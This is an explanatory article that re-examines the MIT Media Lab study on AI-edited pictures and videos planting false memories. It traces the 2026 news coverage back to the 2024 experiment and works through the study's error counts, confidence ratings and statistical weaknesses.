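# Confidence in AI-Induced False Memories: The MIT Media Lab Study

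## What was reported in October 2026, and what the terms mean

In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab, people looked at a set of pictures and then saw either the originals again or AI-altered versions of them. Those who saw altered versions misremembered the originals more often. The group that watched short AI-generated videos of the altered pictures made the most errors and was also the most confident in them.

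Psychologists call this kind of error a false memory and have studied it for decades, largely because courts and police depend on what people say they remember. For most of that time, researchers who wanted to plant a false memory with a picture had to edit the photograph by hand and then guide the participant through interviews. AI tools now do the editing in seconds, and Apple, Google and Samsung build them into the photo apps on ordinary phones. The participants' confidence in their false memories is more troubling than the errors themselves, which few memory researchers would find surprising. That confidence made headlines in several languages in October 2026.

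### The October 2026 coverage and the date of the experiment

On 15 October 2026 The Washington Post ran a feature on AI and memory, for which it interviewed Pattie Maes, the MIT professor whose team ran the experiment. Other outlets retold it within days. *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that participants viewed a series of photographs, took a break, and then saw either the same photographs or AI-altered versions. Those who saw the altered versions misremembered the originals more often and were overconfident in those memories. *Un experimento del MIT demuestra cómo la IA puede manipular lo que recordamos* (Montoro, 2026) added that the experiment used 200 people and 24 everyday photographs (a wedding, a street, a race), and that the edits changed facial expressions, inserted soldiers or altered the signs of climate change. According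 to Montoro, Maes told the Post that she considers all of this very dangerous.

Yildirim gave no date for the experiment. Leong (2026), in *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence*, called it recent. The Chinese technology site DoNews dated the experiment itself to October 2026 in *研究证实AI篡改图像可植入虚假记忆* (2026), a news flash with a notice that an AI model wrote it.

The study is at least two years older than that. Its details match Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), *Synthetic Human Memories*, which five researchers posted as a preprint in September 2024. The five include Maes and Elizabeth Loftus of the University of California, Irvine, the psychologist best known for showing how easily suggestion can alter memory. Their 200 participants looked through 24 pictures, played Pac-Man for two minutes and then saw a second set. The edits changed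 a woman's expression and a runner's ethnicity, added a military vehicle and removed melting ice. One detail differs, because Montoro says signs of climate change were added to the pictures, whereas the researchers removed them. This is much more likely to be a mistake in the retelling than a sign of a second experiment with the same numbers of people and pictures and the same kinds of edit.

The final version, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), *Synthetic Human Memories*, appeared on 25 April 2025 in the proceedings of CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference held that year in Yokohama. Other journalists covered the work well before the Post did. New Scientist reported on the altered pictures on 26 September 2024. The following August, Flam (2025) devoted a column, *AI Doesn't Just Lie*, to Loftus's collaboration with MIT.

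Maes could still have given the Post new results, since the MIT Media Lab described the interview as being about "new findings from her yearslong investigation" into AI and cognition. But the lab named no new study, and its page about AI and false memories lists three experiments, all from 2024 and 2025. Around October 2026, its programme on AI and human psychology publicised other work, chiefly ImpactBench, a benchmark that measures how AI affects people's well-being.

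The lab has newer data on related subjects. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (Conner-Simons, 2026) describes a month-long study in which people who used AI systems to check facts became worse at spotting misinformation once they lost access to their chatbots. That study concerned how people judge news, not how they remember something seen earlier. An undated project on the lab's site, *Seeing Is Not Believing*, concerns how realistic AI videos shake people's confidence in authentic ones, which is nearly the opposite problem. There is no sign of a newer MIT dataset on false memories from pictures. Maes may have unpublished results, but the numbers that circulated in October 2026 come from the 2024 experiment.

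Part of the confusion probably arose because some of the research in the news that autumn really was new. In late September, Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) covered an experiment from Georgetown University and the University of Washington in which misleading AI summaries of a video cut the accuracy of people's memory from 84% to 45%. Montoro presented the MIT result as one case in a larger body of new research on memories of crimes, political events and films, so a reader could easily assume that the MIT result was new too.

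The headlines of September 2024, August 2025 and October 2026 all came from one experiment, with 50 people in each of its four groups, so they are not three separate confirmations of the effect. The researchers edited their pictures with the AI features of Adobe Photoshop and turned them into five-second clips with Luma's video generator, Dream Machine, using the 2024 versions of both tools. Generators have improved a great deal since. More convincing videos might mislead people more, or people who now expect fakes might trust any video less, and we can't tell which from the 2024 data.

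The retellings also overstated the result. InternetUA's *ШІ здатний змінювати спогади людей* (2026), a third-hand Ukrainian report, said participants expressed "absolute confidence" in their false memories, but even the most confident group averaged about 5.4 on a scale that goes up to 7. Leong wrote of people confidently remembering events that never took place, whereas the researchers asked about details of photographs, such as whether a bride was smiling. Yildirim's account of the experiment leaves out the videos, which had the largest effects on both errors and confidence.

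### False memory and the misinformation effect

A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened differently. Examples range from an invented childhood episode to a smile remembered on the wrong face. Lying is excluded because a person with a false memory believes it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues say this belief is why false memories are harder to correct than ordinary misinformation.

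Loftus's best-known demonstration is the "Lost in the Mall" study of the 1990s. Participants read short accounts of childhood events. Relatives had supplied the true ones, and the researchers had made one up, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall as a small child. When participants were later asked what they remembered of each event, 25% reported some memory of the invented one. In a recent replication with a larger sample, 35% did.

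In that study, the false account led to the memory, rather than people filling gaps in their memory of a real trip to the mall with guesses. This is an extreme case of the misinformation effect, in which false information that a person encounters after an event changes their memory report of it. More often, the event is real and only a detail changes. Loftus and John Palmer had shown this earlier using films of car accidents. People who had watched the same crash gave higher estimates of the cars' speed when a later question said the cars had "smashed" into each other than when it said they had "contacted" each other.

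Pictures, like words, can create false memories. In an earlier experiment that Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe, half of the participants developed a complete or partial false memory after seeing a fake photograph from their childhood and doing guided imagery exercises over three interviews. The MIT experiment also uses fake pictures, but without an interviewer. As in the car-crash study, participants see something, encounter a false version of it, and then answer questions about the original. Here the false version is a real picture that AI has partly changed. Pataranutaporn and colleagues distinguish such edits from deepfakes, which fabricate an entire scene or speech, and they suspect that people are less on guard against small changes to something they have already seen.

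In the MIT data, "false memory" has a narrower, more mechanical meaning. For each picture, participants could agree or disagree that the original had contained some detail, or say they were unsure. The researchers counted every wrong "agree" or "disagree" as a false memory, so the count includes errors from guessing, inattention and ordinary forgetting as well as those caused by the edited pictures. The control group, who saw the originals twice, also made some of these errors. No single wrong answer can be traced to an edit with certainty, so the misinformation effect is the difference between the groups.

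This way of counting also means that the MIT percentages are not directly comparable with the older ones. The 25% in the mall study is the share of people who came to remember one invented event, while the MIT percentages are shares of answers, spread over a dozen pictures per person.

### Confidence, accuracy, calibration and resolution

Accuracy is the share of a person's answers that are right. Confidence is the person's rating of how sure they are. Researchers compare them in two ways, and an invented example shows why both are needed.

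Ruth and Omar watch the same film and answer ten open questions about it, such as what colour the car was. After each answer, they give the percentage chance that they are right. Each gets seven right. Ruth says 70% every time, while Omar says 85% for each of his right answers and 35% for each of his three wrong ones. The last row of the table shows hypothetical results for Omar if he took the test after seeing misleading pictures related to those three questions.

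| | Right answers | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 7 of 10 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Omar | 7 of 10 | 85% | 35% | 70% |
| Omar, after misleading pictures | 7 of 10 | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Ruth is perfectly calibrated because she claims 70% confidence and gets 70% of her answers right. Omar's average confidence also matches his score, but he is a little off on a stricter check that takes each confidence level separately. The answers he held at 85% confidence were all right, and the ones he held at 35% were all wrong.

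Resolution is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones. Ruth has no resolution because she is equally confident in both, so a listener couldn't tell which three of her answers to drop. Omar's confidence is 50 points lower when he is wrong, so a listener who ignores every answer he holds with less than 50% confidence keeps all seven right answers and discards all three errors. This makes Omar a far more useful witness, even though Ruth is better calibrated.

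After seeing the misleading pictures, Omar still gets seven out of ten right, so his accuracy is unchanged. But his average confidence now exceeds his score by 15 points. His resolution has also dropped to zero, because he used to be less confident in his mistakes and is now as confident in them as in his correct answers. A test that counted only errors would not detect these changes.

The MIT participants rated their confidence from 1 ("extremely lacking confidence") to 7 ("extremely confident"). A rating of 5 doesn't correspond to a 70% chance of being right, or to any other probability, so the ratings can't be used to measure calibration in the strict sense, which compares stated probabilities with the share of answers that are right. Resolution, or how well the ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones, is easier to examine because it doesn't depend on what each point on the scale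 means. It gets worse if people become more confident in their wrong answers while their confidence in the right ones stays the same.

### The two questions

In the MIT experiment, the group that saw the most heavily altered material was right less often and more confident when wrong. The added confidence is surprising because one might expect people who had seen two conflicting versions of a picture to be more hesitant about the original. Any explanation has to account for both the lower accuracy and the greater confidence in wrong answers.

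The second question is whether misplaced confidence matters more than the number of errors. Pataranutaporn and colleagues lean toward thinking it does. They call the high confidence perhaps the most disconcerting part of their results, because people act on what they feel certain of, persuade others of it, and may become more open to further false information. But the study found a larger effect on the number of false memories. Participants who saw videos of edited pictures had roughly twice as many as the control group, while their confidence in those memories was about a fifth higher. A false memory that a witness doubts can also do a lot of damage if nobody asks how sure they are. Whether confidence matters more therefore depends on how listeners respond to it, and on whether a witness's doubt stops them from believing errors.

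## The MIT experiment and the errors it produced

Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited participants in the United States through CloudResearch, an online service that supplies people for studies. Participants were between 20 and 73 years old, with an average age of 38, and half were women. As a cover story, the researchers told them they would look at some pictures, then at "filtered" versions of the same pictures, and then give feedback on the filter. The researchers disclosed in the consent form that the study might involve deception, but participants did not know that their memory would be tested.

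### The procedure

Each participant had two minutes to swipe through the 24 photographs, as on Instagram, or about five seconds per picture. They could move back and forth, but couldn't return to the set once they had finished. They then played Pac-Man for two minutes as a filler task, which psychologists use to stop people rehearsing what they have just seen. After the game, participants looked through a second set of 24 photographs, which depended on their group, and then answered one question about each of the 24 originals.

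Participants answered questions such as "Did you remember seeing a military vehicle in the picture?" while looking at the photograph again with the important part masked, so they knew which picture the question was about but couldn't see the answer. They chose "agree", "disagree" or "unsure" and rated their confidence. Some questions were about things that the edits had added, where "agree" was the wrong answer, and others were about things that the edits had removed, where "disagree" was wrong. The researchers balanced the two kinds so that a participant who tends to say yes to everything wouldn't automatically end up with a high count of false memories.

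The second set of pictures was either edited or unedited, and participants saw it as either stills or videos. The researchers randomly assigned people to the four groups in this two-by-two design. The control group saw the original stills again, the edited-image group saw edited stills, the unedited-video group saw videos of the original stills, and the edited-video group saw videos of the edited stills. Video generators have to add movement that no photograph contains, so the researchers needed the unedited-video group to tell whether the edits or just the animation had misled people who saw edited videos.

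Some of the Photoshop edits changed a person, such as the gender of someone in a group photo. Others changed an object, by adding a stop sign to a street or removing military uniforms, and others changed the surroundings, such as the background or time of day. For the videos, the researchers mostly used the automatic setting in Luma's Dream Machine and wrote extra prompts only for the few pictures it handled poorly.

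The researchers edited only 12 of the 24 pictures. The edited-image group saw the other 12 unchanged, and the edited-video group saw them as videos of the unedited originals. This gave the researchers a check on the groups. If the edited-video group had happened to contain more forgetful people, or if altered pictures had made people careless about everything, those participants would have made more errors on the 12 unedited pictures too. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on those pictures in wrong, right or "unsure" answers. With about 50 people in a group, this check could have missed a small difference, but it would probably have picked up anything close to a doubling of errors.

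### Errors and correct answers in each group

The main results concern the 12 pictures that the researchers edited. The table gives each group's average number of wrong, right and "unsure" answers; the "unsure" column is 12 minus the other two.

| Group | False memories (wrong answers) | Correct answers | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.27 | 7.94 | 1.80 |
| Unedited-video | 2.84 | 6.98 | 2.18 |
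| Edited-image | 3.77 | 6.47 | 1.76 |
| Edited-video | 4.64 | 5.26 | 2.10 |

The edited-video group got 39% of these questions wrong and the control group 19%, hence the headline figure of "twice as many false memories". The number of "unsure" answers barely changed, so seeing two conflicting versions didn't make people more hesitant to answer, and nearly all of the extra wrong answers replaced right ones.

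The number of errors varied a lot from person to person. In the edited-video group, the standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically fall from the average, was about 2.3 pictures. A participant who did one standard deviation better than that group's average made about as many errors as the average person in the control group. Some people in the control group made more errors than many who saw edited videos.

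The researchers compared the groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all participants by their number of errors and checks whether the ranks differ between groups more than chance would explain. They then compared the groups in pairs. Both groups that saw edited pictures made significantly more errors than the control group, and the edited-video group made significantly more than the unedited-video group. In each case, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times if the groups were alike.

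Those are the only significant differences in errors that Pataranutaporn and colleagues list. Errors rose from 2.27 to 2.84 when unedited images became videos, and from 3.77 to 4.64 when edited images did, but both increases could be chance. This is weaker evidence than the researchers' summary suggests when it says that videos "amplify" the number of false memories. Correct answers support the claim better. The edited-video group gave 5.26 and the edited-image group 6.47, a significant difference (p = 0.008). Edited videos probably harmed memory more than edited images did, but the evidence that edits harmed memory at all is much stronger.

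The two-by-two design also allows a rough estimate of how much editing and animation each contributed to the errors. Compared with the control group, editing alone added 1.50 errors and animation alone added 0.58. If these effects simply added up, the edited-video group would have made 2.08 more errors than the control group, but it made 2.38 more. The difference of 0.30 is small, and the researchers did not test whether it was more than noise, so the averages give little reason to think that editing and animation have an extra effect when combined. Most of the effect came from the edits, with a smaller and less certain contribution from the animation.

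The researchers were inconsistent in how they handled multiple comparisons. Anyone who compares many pairs of groups will find some differences by chance, so statisticians apply a correction that makes it harder for a difference to count as significant. The researchers name the strict Bonferroni correction in their methods but use the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg correction in their results. This doesn't matter for the error counts, because every significant difference above would also survive the stricter correction.

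### Kinds of picture, kinds of edit, and age

Four of the 12 edited pictures showed daily life, four were of the sort found in the news, and four were documentary or archive pictures. Errors rose in the same order across the participant groups for all three types of picture. The evidence was weakest for daily life, though still significant. The researchers take this as a sign that the effect is general, which is reasonable but based on only four pictures of each type.

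They also sorted the errors by what the edit had changed. This was an exploratory analysis, without significance tests.

| What the edit changed | Control | Unedited-video | Edited-image | Edited-video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 24% | 42% | 45% |
| Objects | 16% | 19% | 21% | 37% |
| Environment | 10% | 16% | 25% | 33% |

Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that details of people are hard to remember even without AI, that AI distorts them relatively little, and that environmental details are the most vulnerable. That conclusion depends on using ratios. Environmental errors rose the most relative to the control group because that group made so few of them. (The researchers put the increase at 2.2 times, but their percentages give 3.5.) In percentage points, errors in the edited-video group rose by 26 for people, 24 for the environment and 21 for objects, so the three kinds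 of edit raised errors by similar amounts. The kinds of edit differed most clearly in the stills, where changing a person raised errors by 23 points and changing an object raised them by only 5.

I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from this breakdown. The control group's three rates average about 15%, well below its overall rate of 19%, so the breakdown must leave out some of the 12 edited pictures. The percentages are consistent with three pictures of each kind, or nine in total. With three pictures in each row of the table, one unusually convincing edit or badly worded question could account for the whole pattern.

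Age was the only personal characteristic that predicted errors. In a regression that also included gender, education, familiarity with AI filters, two self-reports about memory or mental effort, and distrust of media and institutions, each extra year of age was associated with 0.031 fewer false memories (p = 0.01). The researchers call the effect small. It is small per year, but a 30-year age difference corresponds to almost one fewer false memory, which is not trivial compared with the 1.50 that edited stills added. However, a model with eight variables has roughly an 8% chance of producing at least one result this strong by luck.

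The researchers infer that younger people are more susceptible to AI-edited media, perhaps because they see more of it and trust it more, or because they pay attention differently. But their reported model relates age to the number of errors, not to the effect of the edits. To show greater susceptibility, they would need to find a wider gap between the edited groups and the control group among younger participants. Younger participants may have made more errors just because they swiped through the originals faster.

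### What a wrong answer shows

To have a false memory, a person has to remember something, and a wrong answer in the MIT test doesn't guarantee that they did.

The wording of the questions is part of the problem, because it can make ordinary forgetting count as a false memory. The questions begin "Did you remember seeing", and one asks about a man in a military uniform. Suppose the original showed the uniform and the edit removed it. A participant who has forgotten the uniform can truthfully disagree, because they don't remember seeing it, but the researchers would count this as a false memory. The participant could have chosen "unsure", but "disagree" is the literal answer to the question.

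Guessing must also account for some of the errors. Someone who remembers nothing and picks "agree" or "disagree" at random will be wrong half the time. If every error in the control group were such a guess, its 19% of wrong answers would imply another 19% that were right by luck, and people would have remembered the detail in about 47% of cases, which is plausible. The same calculation for the edited-video group, with 39% wrong and 44% right, leaves only about 5% of answers that came from memory, which is hard to believe of people who had looked at the originals a few minutes earlier. So random guessing can't explain the difference between the groups, and the edits must have pulled many answers towards the altered version.

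This pull doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's memory of the original changed. A participant who never noticed whether the street had a stop sign, and then saw one in the second picture, might reasonably infer that the first picture had one too. A participant might also have misunderstood which version the question was about. The test instructions said the questions were about the original images, but only two of the 24 questions repeated the word "original", and participants had expected to give feedback on a filter. Anyone who mistakenly answered about the filtered picture would be counted as having a false memory, and would probably be confident in the answer because they had just seen that picture.

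The control group saw the correct version of each key detail twice, while the edited groups saw it once and then saw something else in its place. Some of the difference between 2.27 and 4.64 errors may therefore come from the missing second look rather than from the false information. To measure this, the researchers would have needed a fifth group that saw no second set, or saw one with the key details masked. The 12 unedited pictures can't separate the two effects, because every group saw their correct details twice.

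The participants had seen the original pictures only minutes before the test began, so they had a better chance of remembering them than a witness whom the police interview weeks later. This makes their errors more striking. But they had seen the second set even more recently, and after a short delay it is easy to answer from whichever picture came last. The researchers could have separated people who knew that the two versions differed from people who had lost track of the original by asking whether each detail appeared in the first picture, the second, both or neither.

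Other researchers have had similar doubts about this sort of test. *Effects of a Semantically Irrelevant Virtual Reality Experience on Memory and Emotion* describes an experiment in which people had to tell genuine images of a house fire from fakes made with Adobe Firefly, an AI image generator. The researchers found no difference in accuracy between their groups and suspected that a forced recognition test may not be the best way to measure how well people remember an event.

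Even with these caveats, the MIT effect is real. Participants were assigned to groups at random, the effect was large, and it appeared only on the pictures that the researchers had edited. Seeing an altered picture made people worse at reporting what the original had shown. It is unknown how often this happened because their memory had changed, and how often because of an inference or a misunderstanding.

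### Limitations and newer tools

Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Participants saw the altered material once and briefly, whereas people online may see the same fake repeatedly. The researchers expect repetition to strengthen the effect, as it has in earlier studies of false memory. All of the participants lived in the United States, and 24 pictures can't represent everything that AI produces. The researchers also did not test how long the false memories lasted or how well they resisted correction, so the errors might have faded by the next day. Finally, participants did not edit the images themselves. People who alter their own photographs may be better protected as long as they remember doing so.

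The pictures showed strangers and public figures, not the participants' own lives, and the researchers avoided edits that could damage a reputation or provoke a dangerous reaction. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about memories of a crime or a family event. No group saw pictures that a person had edited by hand, so the results can't show that AI edits mislead people more than manual ones.

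Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with tools newer than those of 2024. Recent work on related subjects addresses different questions. *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), for example, is about generative photo editing as a way of remembering.

Still images have become more convincing. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, report that people can't tell AI-generated faces from real photographs even when they know the face. Animated stills, the kind of video the MIT team used, have lagged behind. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to judge whether clips were real or made by newer generators, including Google's Veo 3. Participants were right 60% of the time overall, but they correctly identified 79% of the clips generated from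 a still image and 43% of those generated from a text description.

If people can still spot most animated stills in 2026, many of the MIT participants probably found the 2024 clips artificial, and the clips were labeled "AI-enhanced" anyway. Yet the edited-video group made the most errors. A video apparently doesn't have to pass as real to affect what people report about the original, so greater realism might increase the effect less than one would expect. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025) provides some indirect evidence the other way. In its preregistered experiment, people were more likely to believe a false headline when the AI image beside it looked realistic and seemed to provide strong evidence. But that experiment measured belief in a headline, and the participants had no original picture to remember.

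Plausibility may matter as much as image quality. Requarth (2026) interviewed Loftus for an essay about Sora, a defunct OpenAI app that people used to make realistic videos of themselves. Loftus said that AI images and videos could contaminate memory, but that people would reject a picture of themselves in a Siberian prison because they would know they had never been there. A sharper picture wouldn't change that. Most of the MIT edits were easy to believe, such as a stop sign on a street, and the tools of 2024 could already produce them.

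## How sure people were of their false memories

Pataranutaporn and colleagues averaged participants' 1-to-7 confidence ratings separately for wrong, right and "unsure" answers and compared the four groups. The table gives their results for wrong answers on the 12 edited pictures.

| Group | Average confidence in false memories | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.54 | 2.04 |
| Unedited-video | 4.38 | 2.22 |
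| Edited-image | 5.03 | 1.09 |
| Edited-video | 5.41 | 1.45 |

The edited-video group was 0.88 points more confident in its errors than the control group. The researchers express this as a ratio of 1.19, but the ratio means little because it depends on how the scale is numbered. It would have been 1.25 if the same seven options had run from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7. Standard deviations are more informative because they show the difference relative to how much people vary. The two groups differed by about half a standard deviation in confidence and about 1.2 standard deviations in the number of errors. Because the groups were small, the true difference in confidence could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6 points.

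Even the control group, who saw only the original pictures and saw them twice, were fairly sure of the things they got wrong. Their confidence score of 4.54 is above the middle of the scale.

The groups did not differ significantly in their confidence in right answers (p = 0.17) or "unsure" answers (p = 0.87). On the 12 pictures that the researchers had left unedited, the groups were about equally sure of their wrong answers (p = 0.78), so the edited-video group probably didn't just happen to contain more people who tend to give high confidence ratings.

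### Still pictures and videos

News accounts such as Yildirim's linked the overconfidence to AI-altered photographs. The MIT Media Lab says on its project page that edited images and videos together raised confidence. The researchers write in their discussion section that edited images gave people a misplaced sense of certainty.

Their statistics support this only for the videos. The edited-video group was significantly more confident in its errors than the control group (p = 0.014), the unedited-video group (p = 0.015) and the edited-image group (p = 0.024). The researchers list no other significant differences in confidence, even between the control group and the edited-image group, whose averages are half a point apart.

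The difference in confidence between the control and edited-image groups was also far from statistically significant. The researchers again compared the groups by average rank, this time ranking participants by confidence. The three published p-values compare the edited-video group with each of the others, so they can be used to work out how far apart the other groups' average ranks were. The control and edited-image groups had almost the same average rank, and the p-value for the difference between them would be about 0.8.

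Two groups can have the same average rank but different average ratings if a few people in one group give very low ratings, which pull down the average rating a lot but affect the ranks less. The control group's large standard deviation fits this explanation. Most of its members may have been about as sure of their errors as the people who saw edited stills, while a minority gave far lower ratings. Those very low ratings may not reflect how people felt, for a reason discussed below.

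### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Whether the ratings lost resolution also depends on how sure people were of their correct answers. The researchers chart this confidence without giving the averages as numbers, but the averages can be estimated from the "weighted score" they report.

The researchers calculated this score by adding up a participant's confidence ratings for right answers and subtracting the ratings for wrong ones. "Unsure" answers counted as zero. Scores for the 12 edited pictures could range from −84 (all wrong with full confidence) to 84 (all right with full confidence).

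The control group's average score was 32.06. Its members made 2.27 errors each, at an average confidence of 4.54, so wrong answers took about 10.3 points off the score. Right answers must therefore have added about 42.3 points, or 5.33 for each of the 7.94 right answers. The same steps give the other rows.

| Group | Weighted score | Confidence in right answers (estimate) | Confidence in wrong answers | Gap |
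|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 32.06 | 5.33 | 4.54 | 0.80 |
| Unedited-video | 24.76 | 5.33 | 4.38 | 0.95 |
| Edited-image | 15.80 | 5.37 | 5.03 | 0.34 |
| Edited-video | 3.04 | 5.35 | 5.41 | −0.06 |

These estimates come from multiplying two group averages, which ignores any link between the two. They would be somewhat off if, for example, the people who made the most errors were also unusually sure of them. Still, the estimates for right answers are nearly identical in all four groups, which fits the researchers' finding of no significant difference.

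People in the control group were about 0.8 points surer when they were right than when they were wrong, while those in the edited-video group were equally sure either way. On these figures, the edited videos removed whatever resolution the confidence ratings had. The same happened in the example of Omar after the misleading pictures, except that the MIT participants also made more errors.

Even in the control group, whose memories had not been distorted, confidence ratings did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so there was little of that information for the edited video to remove. Among the answers where control participants chose "agree" or "disagree", 22% were wrong. If a listener weighted each of those answers by its confidence rating, wrong answers would still make up 20% of the total weight. In the edited-video group, wrong answers made up 47% with or without the weighting.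 Trusting only answers with a high rating, such as 7, might work better, but checking that would require the individual ratings.

The weighted score also isn't strong evidence about confidence, even though the difference between the groups would arise by chance only about once in 76 million times. The score combines confidence with the number of right and wrong answers, and most of the difference comes from the answer counts. The edited-video group scored 3.04, 29 points below the control group's 32.06. With the same answers but the control group's confidence levels, 5.33 when right and 4.54 when wrong, it would have scored about 7.0. The counts therefore account for 25 of the 29 points, and confidence for the other four.

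(The researchers also made a slip in choosing the test for this score. They took a p-value below 0.05 on a check for normality to mean that the scores were normally distributed, when it means the opposite. By their own plan they should have used the rank-based test. With a difference this large, the conclusion would almost certainly be the same.)

### Whether existing errors became more confident

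The two groups did not make the same mistakes, so the rise in confidence from 4.54 to 5.41 does not necessarily mean that people became surer of any particular mistake.

Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but they still made different kinds of errors. The control group's errors were on details that people tend to miss or forget even without seeing edited videos. The edited-video group presumably made many of those errors too, plus others on details its members would otherwise have got right. Average confidence in false memories can rise because people are more confident in these added errors, even if their confidence in the other errors is unchanged.

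Suppose 2.27 of the edited-video group's 4.64 errors were ordinary ones, matching the control group's errors in both number and average confidence (4.54). The confidence ratings for all 4.64 errors added up to about 25.1 points, and the ordinary errors would account for 10.3 of them. That leaves 14.8 points for the 2.37 extra errors, or about 6.2 each. In this scenario, the videos added new errors that people were even more sure of than they were of their correct answers, but didn't make them any surer of their ordinary errors.

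Nearly all of the extra errors replaced right answers, and people rated their confidence in right answers at about 5.35. If they had been equally confident in the new errors, the group's average would have been 4.95, which would explain a little under half of the rise. The rest would have to come from extra confidence in the new errors, more confidence in ordinary errors, or both.

For the edited stills, replacement goes further. It would bring the average to 4.86, and the actual figure was 5.03.

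The videos may have made people surer of everything they got wrong, in which case watching one would also make a witness more confident in ordinary mistakes. Or they may only have added confident new errors about the details that someone had changed. The results for the unedited pictures support the second explanation, since confidence in errors about them did not differ significantly between the groups. But the same pattern would appear if participants mistakenly answered about the second picture instead of the first.

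To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers would need to analyze each picture separately. For example, they could compare the confidence of the control group members who got the stop-sign question wrong with that of people who got it wrong after seeing the edit. Even that would compare different kinds of people. A cleaner design would ask everyone about the original before and after the second viewing, although the first round of questions might affect memory.

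### The statistical evidence for the rise

The overall test of whether confidence in false memories differed between the groups gave p = 0.035. If the groups were really alike, a difference this large would occur by chance in about one in 28 experiments. For the number of errors, that probability is less than one in five million.

The researchers are inconsistent about whether a p-value of 0.035 counts as significant. They call the differences significant, but in the same sentence they print "P=0.0354, P>0.05", even though 0.0354 is less than 0.05. This may be only a typing error. But elsewhere in the same results, for the number of right answers and the weighted score, they use a much stricter threshold of about 0.007, which 0.035 would not meet.

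That threshold is almost exactly 0.05 divided by 7. The Bonferroni correction divides by the number of tests, and the main analysis has seven outcomes: the number of wrong, right and "unsure" answers, confidence in each of the three, and the weighted score. The three outcomes that involve counts of right or wrong answers have p-values well below the threshold. The p-value for confidence in false memories is five times the threshold, and it would be 0.06 under the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg correction applied to the same seven tests.

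Correcting for all seven outcomes may be too strict, because they overlap and one of the study's four research questions is whether videos increase both the number of false memories and people's confidence in them. If only those two outcomes were counted, the confidence result would pass the lenient correction but still fail the Bonferroni correction, which would have a threshold of 0.025.

The comparisons between pairs of groups have a similar problem. The researchers say they used the Benjamini-Hochberg method to correct for the six possible pairs, but the p-values they print appear to be uncorrected. The overall test and the pairwise tests both use the groups' average ranks, so the overall statistic, reported as 8.581, can be recomputed from the three pairwise p-values. If those p-values are uncorrected, the result is 8.59, which matches within rounding. If they were already corrected,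 the smallest one alone would require an overall statistic of at least 9.3.

The same calculation suggests that the values for the error counts are also uncorrected. They are so small that correcting them makes no difference, but correction does matter for the confidence results.

| Comparison with the edited-video group | As printed | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.014 | 0.045 | 0.083 |
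| Unedited-video | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| Edited-image | 0.024 | 0.047 | 0.141 |

All three differences are barely significant under the correction the researchers name in their results, but none is significant under the one they name in their methods.

A p-value just below 0.05 is not much different from one just above it, and none of this shows that the effect is absent. But the confidence result, unlike the increase in errors, is the kind of finding that often shrinks or disappears when someone repeats the experiment.

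### The published version and the missing data

Pataranutaporn and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in April 2025. Its abstract gives the same ratios as the preprint, 2.05 for errors and 1.19 for confidence, but is worded more carefully than the preprint's discussion. In the abstract, they write that AI-edited visuals "significantly" increased false recollections, but they describe confidence only as highest in the edited-video group.

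The preregistration could settle some of the doubts about thresholds. Researchers preregister a study by recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, so that others can check whether they changed the plan after seeing the results. The MIT team registered theirs on AsPredicted as number 188511. In the preprint, they marked it as not yet public to keep their identities from reviewers. If the plan named confidence in false memories as a main outcome with a threshold of 0.05, their description of the overall result would hold. If it set the threshold at 0.007 for all seven outcomes, the result would not meet their own threshold.

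Neither the plan nor the participants' individual ratings appear to have become public since. The MIT Media Lab's project page has the abstracts and links to press coverage, but no data. The lack of data matters most for a question that someone with the ratings could answer in a few minutes.

### Participants with no false memories

The obvious way to average people's confidence in their false memories is to leave out anyone who had none. But software can easily count those people as zeros, which would look like extreme uncertainty, below the lowest point on the scale. The researchers do not say how they handled these participants.

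People who made no errors would be concentrated in the groups that made few errors. Multiplied by group size, the averages give whole numbers of errors only if the control group had 49 members and the edited-image group 51, instead of 50 each. The 49 people in the control group made 111 errors, or 2.27 each. If those errors were spread among them in a typical way, between four and seven people would have made none. In the edited-video group, which averaged 4.64 errors each, probably at most one person would have made none.

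If seven control participants had no false memories and the researchers entered each of them as zero, the average of 4.54 would mix seven zeros with 42 real averages, and those 42 people would average 5.29. The difference from the edited-video group would shrink from 0.88 points to 0.12. If the researchers also entered one person in the edited-video group as zero, that group's true average would be 5.52 and the difference 0.23. Either way, most of the reported rise would disappear. With four zeros in the control group and none in the edited-video group, the difference would be about 0.5.

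Nobody outside the team knows whether this happened, but several published figures are consistent with it. The standard deviations are largest in the two groups with the fewest errors, where zeros would be most common. If seven of the control group's values were zeros, the other 42 would have a standard deviation of about 0.9, close to the edited-image group's 1.09. Zeros would also explain why the control and edited-image groups had nearly the same average rank even though their average ratings differed.

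The researchers probably left out few people, because the overall statistic depends on how many they included. The p-values imply a statistic of 8.59 if all 200 participants were included, which is close to the published 8.581. If the researchers had left out seven people from the control group, six from the unedited-video group and one from each of the others, the same p-values would imply 8.77, which is too far off to be rounding. If so few were left out, either nearly everyone had at least one false memory, or those without any were still given a value.

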